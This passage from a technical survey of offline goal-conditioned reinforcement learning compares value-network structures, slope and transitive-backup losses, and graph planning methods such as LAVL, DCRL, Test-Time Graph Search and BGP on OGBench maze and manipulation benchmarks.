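| Objective | Network | In mazes | In robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | ordinary | values leak through walls | learns reliably on some tasks |
| GCIVL | IQE | less leakage, higher success | tends to do worse than with the ordinary network |
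| QRL | ordinary | unstable, poor value estimates | fails |
| QRL | IQE | values follow the corridors, highest success | success near zero |

They conclude that QRL's well-shaped values in the maze come from its network, not its objective. But QRL still had higher success rates than GCIVL in the mazes when both used IQE, which complicates that conclusion. QRL's failure with an ordinary network is also weak evidence about the objective. Without the triangle inequality, limits on single steps don't limit longer distances, so nothing restricts how far the objective pushes those distances up.

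In manipulation, the objective seems to cause the collapse, since GCIVL still learned with the same IQE network. The network has a smaller and less consistent effect there. Under another loss, GCXVL, replacing the ordinary network with IQE lowered the best success rate from 47 to 28 percent with one cube but raised it from 37 to 40 percent with two.

Like Ke and colleagues, Kang and colleagues warn that forcing half-trained values to obey the triangle inequality can hinder learning.

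### Separate codes for states and goals

Their alternative is a looser structure, the latent alignment network:

V(s,g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

One encoder, φ_S, turns the state into a list of 64 numbers, and another, φ_G, does the same for the goal. The value is minus the straight-line distance between the two lists. Because the encoders differ, this distance can violate the triangle inequality, and the distance from a state to itself can be greater than zero.

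The full method, LAVL, trains this network with GCIVL's loss plus a smoothness term,

average of max(0, (V(s,g) − V(s′,g))² − δ²),

over recorded steps and random goals. It penalizes a value that changes by more than δ in one step. Kang and colleagues set δ to 1 + (1 − γ)|V̄|, where V̄ is the average value in the training batch. At γ = 0.999 and an average value of −500, δ is 1.5. If the agent can undo each step in one move, the correct value never changes by more than 1, so the term leaves it alone.

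LAVL, which uses a two-level policy like HIQL's, had the best average success rate on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. OTA, a method by Ahn and colleagues that updates values over several steps at a time, did better on the other two, the navigate datasets for the humanoid in the large and giant mazes. The table gives success rates in percent on some of the harder datasets.

| Dataset | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
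|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 50 | 0 | 52 | 95 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 79 | 80 |
| One cube | 53 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Scene | 42 | 5 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

LAVL keeps most of its gain over HIQL without the smoothness term. In a separate test on the giant stitch data, LAVL without the term reached 68 percent success with the ant and 80 percent with the humanoid. HIQL used OGBench's default settings and a different subgoal representation, so the new network may not account for the whole gain. The smoothness term mattered most for the point mass, where it raised success from 28 to 91 percent. It lowered success on the single-cube task from 79 to 66 percent, and adding it to HIQL barely changed the results.

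Kang and colleagues also tested LAVL with other structured networks. MRN is another quasimetric network. The network in the last column uses one encoder for both states and goals, which makes the distance the same in both directions. Each entry is the best result from three strengths of the smoothness term.

| Dataset | Separate encoders | IQE | MRN | One encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, stitch | 91 | 45 | 29 | 46 |
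| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 78 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 80 | 80 | 75 | 83 |
| One cube | 79 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Scene | 87 | 26 | 31 | 14 |

For the ant and the humanoid, all four structures work about equally well. In manipulation, only the separate encoders do well, and on Scene the other three score below the 38 percent that HIQL reaches with an ordinary network. When Kang and colleagues kept the separate encoders but replaced the distance between their outputs with a dot product, success with the humanoid fell from 80 percent to zero.

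The looser structure has a cost that these tasks are unlikely to expose. Let D(s,g) be −V(s,g). The lists of numbers lie in an ordinary space, where going from φ_S(A) to φ_G(L) directly is never longer than going by way of φ_G(A) and φ_S(L). Therefore

D(A,L) ≤ D(A,A) + D(L,A) + D(L,L).

If the network correctly gives every state a distance of zero to itself, this becomes D(A,L) ≤ D(L,A). A robot that can drop from the ledge in one step would then appear able to climb back in one step. To give A→L its correct value of −100 and L→A its correct value of −1, the network would have to get at least one self-distance badly wrong.

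The smoothness term pushes in the same direction. When the goal is L, the recorded drop from L to A should lower the value from 0 to −100 in one step. The term penalizes this correct decrease and pulls the two values together. In the mazes, cube tasks and Scene, the agent can undo most of what it does, so there are few such decreases.

### Fixing the slope of the value

Giammarino, Ni and Qureshi (2025), in *Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary network and add a term to its loss instead. They borrow the eikonal equation, which physicists use to describe how long a wave takes to reach each point in a medium. The added term is

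average of ( ‖∇ₛV(s,g)‖ · S(s) − 1 )²,

where ‖∇ₛV(s,g)‖ is the steepness of the value as the state changes, and S(s) is an assumed speed of travel. They set S to 1 everywhere, so moving one unit through the state space in the steepest direction should change the value by about 1.

This is exactly right for an agent that can move in every direction at the same speed and cost. It discourages flat patches, such as the wrongly high values behind a wall in the earlier leakage example. Walls don't conflict with the term, because it applies only at recorded states, and no recorded state lies inside a wall. The term may also help far from the goal, where noise can easily reverse the ranking of neighboring states.

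Adding the term to HIQL greatly improved several maze results. The table shows the best success rate (%) each run reached during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL with the slope term |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, navigate | 7 | 79 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 3 | 48 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 18 | 68 |
| Ant, teleporter maze, explore | 45 | 15 |
| Ant dribbling a ball, open arena, navigate | 60 | 19 |
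| One cube | 31 | 25 |
| Scene | 52 | 52 |

Giammarino and colleagues attribute the failures with the ball and the cube to the sudden effects of contact. They justify the term by assuming that a small change in state can only cause a proportionally small change in value. But moving the ant's leg slightly may do nothing until the leg touches the ball, and then the ball rolls away. Making S smaller near walls, which requires a map of the maze, didn't help either, and in the giant point maze with navigate data it reduced success from 79 percent to about 40 percent.

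The assumption also fails for unreachable goals. When the robot is in the corridor and the goal is the ledge, the correct value is −100 everywhere in the corridor, so it has no slope. The term still pushes the learned value to slope, which creates a highest point somewhere in the corridor, and a robot following that value would drive there and stop.

### Joining two shorter trips

The triangle inequality can also supply training targets. This line of work usually gives a reward of 1 on arrival, so V(s,g) = γᵈ for a goal d steps away, and values lie between 0 and 1. Distances that add then become values that multiply, and the transitive backup is

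V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) · V(w,g).

At γ = 0.99, two 100-step trips each have a value of 0.366, and their product is 0.134, the correct value for 200 steps. Each round of updates can double the length of the routes covered, so in principle a 1,024-step route needs 10 rounds, compared with about 1,024 for one-step bootstrapping.

The maximum is risky because w can be any state. If one position behind a wall has an inflated value for the goal, the backup can choose it as the halfway point and create a false shortcut for many other states. Later updates can use that shortcut as part of longer trips. Suppose maximization bias takes one step off the estimated length each time two trips are joined. A two-step trip is then underestimated by 1 step, a four-step trip by 2 + 1 = 3, and a 1,024-step trip by 1,023.

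In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues limit this error by choosing w only from states between s and g on the same recorded trajectory. They also replace the strict maximum with an expectile loss. As *GTRL* points out, the method has no target for a state and goal that never occur in that order in one recording, so those values depend entirely on generalization. In stochastic environments, the method is also biased toward lucky outcomes, as GCIVL is, and converges to the value of the luckiest recorded route. For example, if a teleporter sends the agent to a place either 1 step or 10 steps from the goal with equal probability, the backup gives a distance of 2 steps from the entrance, while the correct value corresponds to 6.4 steps.

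*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) removes the choice of w. Its method, DCRL, cuts a recorded segment at its midpoint, then cuts each half the same way until only single steps remain. An 8-step segment gives 8 single steps, 4 two-step pieces, 2 four-step pieces and the whole segment. Training starts with the single steps and works up, so it updates the values of shorter pieces before using them to train the value of a longer one. The target is always the product of the two halves' values, so there is no maximum that could select an overestimated value.

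This part learns only the length of the recorded route. To find shorter routes and join recordings, DCRL adds a second loss, which moves V(s,g) towards γⁿ times the estimated value of the state n steps later in the recording. The goals for this loss include random states, and its expectile gives more weight to higher targets.

Jeon and Lee measured the errors in a line of states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Any intermediate state on the line is equally good, so a loss that favors higher products can only favor noise. Replacing Transitive RL's expectile of 0.7 with an ordinary loss reduced its long-range error. DCRL had the lowest error on the longest lines. With 2,048 states, its error rose to about 9 steps when it trained on segments in random order, but stayed low when it trained on the shortest segments first.

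The same pattern appears on five very long OGBench tasks with datasets of 100 million to a billion transitions. Two older methods that search for w beyond the recorded trajectory averaged about zero percent success, while Transitive RL averaged 45 percent and DCRL 64 percent. On ten standard tasks, letting DCRL pick the best of ten halfway points on the same trajectory lowered its success from 68 to 62 percent. Taking the maximum therefore lowers success much less when every candidate comes from the recorded trajectory.

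DCRL's second loss still trains on the network's own estimates for goals from other recordings, so an inflated value for an unconnected pair can still spread. Success fell to 45 percent without that loss, so removing it is not a solution.

### The missing way back

In the corridor maze, the distances a design produces depend heavily on the assumption behind its structure. The table gives the distances that two of these designs would produce if each fitted the three recordings perfectly.

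| State, goal | True distance | QRL with a quasimetric network | One encoder for states and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E, A | 4 | as large as possible | 4 |
| A, L | unreachable | as large as possible | 1 |
| C, F | 2 | a guess | a guess |

QRL treats the absence of a return path in the dataset as evidence that none exists. This is correct for the ledge, which the agent can't climb back up, but wrong for the corridor, which it can cross in both directions. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so it handles the corridor correctly but underestimates the distance back up the ledge.

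The triangle inequality gives no useful limit for the alcove F because no recording links F to any other cell. The estimate depends on how the encoder represents F's coordinates.

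## Can planning through recorded states correct long-range values?

A planner can score a distant goal by adding up the value network's estimated lengths for short hops between recorded states, instead of using the network's estimate for the whole trip. The network then only has to be accurate about nearby goals.

### Why short hops are easier to judge

To add up hops, a planner first converts each value into a number of steps:

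d(s,g) = log(1 + (1 − γ)V(s,g)) / log γ.

Discounting makes this conversion far more sensitive to value errors at long range. At γ = 0.99, a value that is half a point too high makes a goal 10 steps away look 9.5 steps away, but a goal 500 steps away look only 444 steps away. Fifty 10-step hops, each with the same value error, would add up to about 473 steps, which roughly halves the error in distance.

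Policies are also more reliable at short range. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested agents in the giant ant maze on goals at increasing distances along an expert's route. The agents succeeded less often as the distance grew, even though they had more time for longer trips.

For states from anywhere in the maze, the distances learned by HIQL and GCIQL violated the triangle inequality by an average of 575 to 588 steps. When all the predicted distances were below a short limit, the violations averaged only 1 to 3 steps. Part of this difference is automatic, because a distance below 24 steps can't exceed the sum of two others by more than 24. Distances with small violations are also consistent with each other but can still be inaccurate.

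### Search on the Replay Buffer

*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) turns stored states into a graph. Its agents learned by interacting with their environment, but later offline methods plan in much the same way. The algorithm takes 1,000 visited states, estimates the distance from each one to every other, and removes links whose estimated distance reaches a cutoff (3 steps in most experiments). It then finds the shortest path to the goal through the remaining links, and the policy heads for the first state on that path.

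In simulated houses where the agent observed only images, this method reached about 90 percent of goals up to 20 steps away. The success rates of earlier methods dropped quickly as goals got farther away.

A five-state graph illustrates what the cutoff can and can't do. A robot at S has to reach G by way of P, Q and R. P is close to G but on the other side of a wall, so the network badly underestimates the travel distance between them.

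| Hop | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| S → P | 10 | 10 |
| P → Q | 10 | 9 |
| Q → R | 10 | 11 |
| R → G | 10 | 10 |
| S → G | 40 | 25 |
| P → G | 30 | 4 |

The estimates for the four real hops add up to 40 steps. The direct hop from S to G has a lower estimate of 25 steps, but a cutoff of 12 removes it. The same cutoff keeps the hop from P to G, which has an estimate of only 4. The shortest route is therefore S→P→G, at 14 steps, and it leads into the wall.

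Eysenbach and colleagues call such a hop a wormhole. Accurate estimates elsewhere don't compensate for it, because the search picks the route with the smallest estimated total. This is the same selection effect as maximization bias. A graph of 1,000 states has almost a million possible hops, so even if only one in 100,000 were a wormhole, there would be about ten.

A stricter cutoff can make the problem worse. A cutoff of 11 steps deletes the hop from Q to R and leaves only the false route. Eysenbach and colleagues found that success fell when the cutoff was too low or too high.

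To remedy this, they trained three separate networks and used the average or the maximum of their distances. If the networks estimated 4, 29 and 33 steps from P to G, the average would be 22, and the cutoff would delete the hop. Using three networks raised success by 10 to 20 percent on goals at least 10 steps away. But when the networks shared their image-processing layers, their errors became similar and the wormholes remained. Separate networks may also share some errors, such as the leakage through walls that Kang and colleagues saw with several algorithms.

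### Cutoff or penalty?

Opryshko and colleagues' Test-Time Graph Search adds a graph to an agent already trained offline. It samples 4,000 states from the dataset and replaces the cutoff with a steep penalty on long hops. A hop of estimated length x has weight x if x is less than a limit τ, and x · 1000^(x/τ) otherwise. With τ = 12, a 13-step hop has a weight of about 23,000, so the planner uses it only if no chain of shorter hops reaches the goal.

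The table gives success rates in percent for HIQL. The last column is the share of attempts in which the cutoff left no route to the goal.

| Dataset | No graph | Cutoff | Penalty | No route with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 66 | 81 | 25 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 1 | 2 | 79 | 99 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 4 | 14 | 78 | 84 |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 2 | 53 | 27 | 0 |

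On the stitch data, the cutoff rules out many reachable goals because the network estimates that some necessary hops are too long. The penalty keeps those hops available. The cutoff did better on the explore data, but both results had standard deviations above 30 points.

The learned distances may matter less than these results suggest. When Opryshko and colleagues replaced them with straight-line distances between body positions, which ignore walls, HIQL still succeeded in 83, 60 and 73 percent of attempts on the three stitch datasets. Much of the improvement therefore comes from following recorded states in short hops. Few of those hops seem to cross a wall, but longer ones do. In a related test with the ant, success fell from 67 to 10 percent when each state was linked to its 50 nearest neighbors instead of its 20 nearest.

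The method is also sensitive to its settings. With the ant on the stitch data, doubling τ and the maximum distance to a subgoal lowered success from 79 to 19 percent in one test, although another test of the doubled settings gave 48 percent. Opryshko and colleagues chose the settings partly by running trials in the environment, which a strictly offline agent couldn't do.

### Looking ahead and correcting the values

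Bagatella and Martius use a graph to correct the values themselves, and combine this correction with look-ahead. The agent uses a learned model of the environment to simulate 400 candidate action sequences, each 15 steps long (10 in the button room), and scores each sequence by the value of its final state. After refining the sequences over three rounds, it takes the first action of the best one and plans again.

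Look-ahead can get the agent out of a T-local optimum, such as cell A in the earlier corridor example, if a higher value lies within the planning horizon. If the nearest higher value is 50 steps away, a 15-step plan can't reach it. The proof that look-ahead always works also assumes that the agent carries out its whole plan before planning again, which this agent doesn't do.

For these deeper traps, Bagatella and Martius build a graph of up to 1,000 recorded states, with extra weight on sparsely covered areas. Their reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the values of successive hops multiply:

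V̄(s,g) = max over paths of V(s,w₁) · V(w₁,w₂) · … · V(wₙ,g).

(The paper writes a minimum, but the shortest path it describes corresponds to the maximum.) Before this calculation, the method deletes long hops, using the strictest cutoff that still leaves a path from s to g. The look-ahead then scores its final states with V̄ instead of V.

The automatic cutoff avoids tuning, but it can't separate wormholes from real hops. In the five-state example, the cutoff would be just above 10 steps, which would delete the real hop from Q to R and keep the false one from P to G. Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that with sparse data, the corrected values may reproduce the network's errors.

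They tested each component in the same four environments as before, with 200,000 transitions each, or about two hours of real-time operation. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Large maze | Button room | Pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 14.4 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Look-ahead | 30.1 | 23.2 | 69.3 | 37.9 |
| Look-ahead with corrected values | 70.5 | 41.0 | 64.7 | 36.5 |

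Look-ahead alone produced most of the improvement in the pushing and kitchen tasks. The graph helped in the maze and the button room, which need the longest plans, and more than doubled success in the maze. Its small negative effects in the pushing and kitchen tasks are within the margin of error. Choosing graph states uniformly, without extra weight on sparse areas, sharply reduced success on the long tasks.

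Bagatella and Martius also tried to correct the network directly by continuing its training with a CQL-like penalty on the values of local optima. This method was sensitive to its settings and often made the values too pessimistic.

### Path mirages

Short-range values can also be unreliable. In OGBench's teleporter maze, lucky trips create path mirages, which are routes that look more dependable than they are. Each of the two entrances sends the agent to one of three exits at random. The data contain quick trips from both entrances to every exit, so the expectile loss makes every exit look close. A planner then treats the trip to the best exit as an ordinary short hop, as if the agent could choose its exit. When Bae and colleagues planned with ordinary hop lengths, the agent succeeded about 33 percent of the time.

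Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP) uses recorded states where the future is uncertain as the landmarks in its graph. From each recorded state, a Transformer, a network that predicts sequences, predicts the next five actions and states. The state's uncertainty score is the discounted sum of the entropies of these predictions, where entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. BGP groups the most uncertain states (the top 1 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset) into 50 to 200 clusters and uses the recorded state nearest each cluster's center as a landmark. Every other state joins the cluster of its nearest landmark.

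The score includes uncertainty about actions, so an ordinary junction where recorded trajectories turn both ways can also become a landmark, even though the agent can choose its direction there.

BGP estimates the distance d to the goal by adding up short hops between landmarks. It then gives the hop from landmark v to landmark w the cost

average of max(0, d(k,g) − d(s,g)),

where s is a state in v's cluster and k is a state in any cluster that recordings reach after w. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from its goal and considers entering a teleporter whose exits are 20, 20 and 80 steps from it. The average is (0 + 0 + 30)/3 = 10. If the third exit is a dead end, its distance is infinite, so the cost is infinite too and BGP deletes the hop. (The paper's text also mentions negative costs for hops that make progress, which this formula doesn't allow.)

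A planner that followed this rule literally would give up on any goal beyond a teleporter with a dead-end exit, even though a two-in-three chance of success is better than none. Bae and colleagues report that their planner still uses teleporters when a goal requires them. The rule also works only if the data include the bad outcome. With only three recorded trips through a teleporter, there would be a 30 percent chance that none ended at the dead end.

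Finally, BGP trains HIQL on short segments. It cuts each recording wherever the agent moves into another landmark's cluster, then takes both states and goals from windows of three consecutive segments. Training therefore never pairs a state with a goal from another recording, which removes the main source of unconnected pairs. But the graph may still need values between landmarks that never appeared in the same window, which HIQL has to estimate by generalizing.

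### Results in the teleporter mazes

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAS, the strongest earlier graph method in the comparison. GAS uses a single encoder to map states to codes, so that the straight-line distance between two codes approximates the number of steps between their states. It leaves out states where the recorded agent was moving inefficiently, groups the rest at regular intervals of this distance, and links groups that are close together.

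GAS doesn't account for chance. Its distances are also the same in both directions, so it has the same ledge problem as other single-encoder methods. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) criticizes symmetric distances like these and plans with a directional distance instead.

The table gives success rates in percent in the teleporter mazes.

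| Dataset | HIQL | CGCIVL | GAS | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 42 | 29 | 39 | 90 |
| Ant, stitch | 36 | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Ant, explore | 34 | 53 | 32 | 93 |
| Point mass, navigate | 18 | 28 | 17 | 99 |
| Point mass, stitch | 34 | 37 | 6 | 98 |

The scores for GAS with the point mass may partly reflect its settings. Opryshko and colleagues found that GAS succeeded in at most 5 percent of attempts in the giant point mazes when they kept the settings used for the ant.

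Bae and colleagues also changed one part of BGP at a time and averaged the results over the ant's navigate and stitch data.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full BGP | 91 |
| Training on whole trajectories | 84 |
| Random landmarks | 69 |
| Direct long-range values instead of sums of hops | 47 |
| Ordinary hop lengths as costs | 44 |

Using the network's direct estimate of the distance to the goal almost halved success, even though the landmarks and the cost rule stayed the same. This is strong evidence that adding up short hops improves long-range estimates. But using ordinary hop lengths as costs worked equally badly, so in this maze BGP needs both the better distances and the check on unlucky branches.

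In another test, Bae and colleagues varied the number of teleporter entrances. On the stitch data, HIQL failed with no entrances and succeeded about a third of the time with some, because the teleporters occasionally took it where it needed to go. BGP still succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts with four entrances.

The main results use the best settings that Bae and colleagues found for each dataset. For the ant with navigate data, picking one of 60 combinations of settings at random would give an expected success rate of 65 percent, still well above the other methods in the table.

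Checking for unlucky branches seems to matter less where there are no teleporters. With the ant, GAS scored 96 percent to BGP's 93 on the large stitch data, and the two tied on the giant stitch data.

### What planning costs

The amount of extra computation depends on the method. Bagatella and Martius report that a policy network can make more than 100 decisions per second. Look-ahead reduces this to about three per second, and adding the graph reduces it to about one every three seconds. (The paper lists these two speeds in the reverse order, apparently by mistake.) They assume a data-collection rate of 30 actions per second. At that rate, the full method would be about 100 times too slow for real-time use, although they expect better code to speed it up considerably.

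Planning a route once per attempt takes much less time. Test-Time Graph Search takes around a second to find a route and then adds about 1.5 milliseconds per step. BGP does most of its extra work in advance, and its total running time was 7,563 seconds, compared with 4,686 for HIQL and 8,841 for GAS.

A larger problem is that a graph can't supply stopping points where the data have none. Opryshko and colleagues tested HIQL with the ant on the giant stitch data, and success rose from 29 percent with 125 graph states to 77 percent with 4,000. But on four robot-arm tasks, adding a graph to GCIQL improved success by at most 2 percentage points. They attribute this to test goals that lie outside the main body of the data and have few recorded states on the way to them. On three of these tasks, the longest hop in the plan covered 46 to 62 percent of the estimated distance to the goal, compared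 with 4 to 22 percent in the mazes. A planner in the corridor maze would have the same problem with the alcove F. It could guide the robot to cell D, but the last hop would depend on the network's extrapolated estimate.

The graph's hops also depend on the learned values. If the network treats recorded moves as reversible, the planner can find the way back from E to A, but the graph will also include the impossible climb from A to L.

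Allowing only recorded moves would exclude both routes. BGP applies a version of this rule in the humanoid, image-based and robot-arm tasks, where it keeps a move only if it appears in the dataset at least 20 times.
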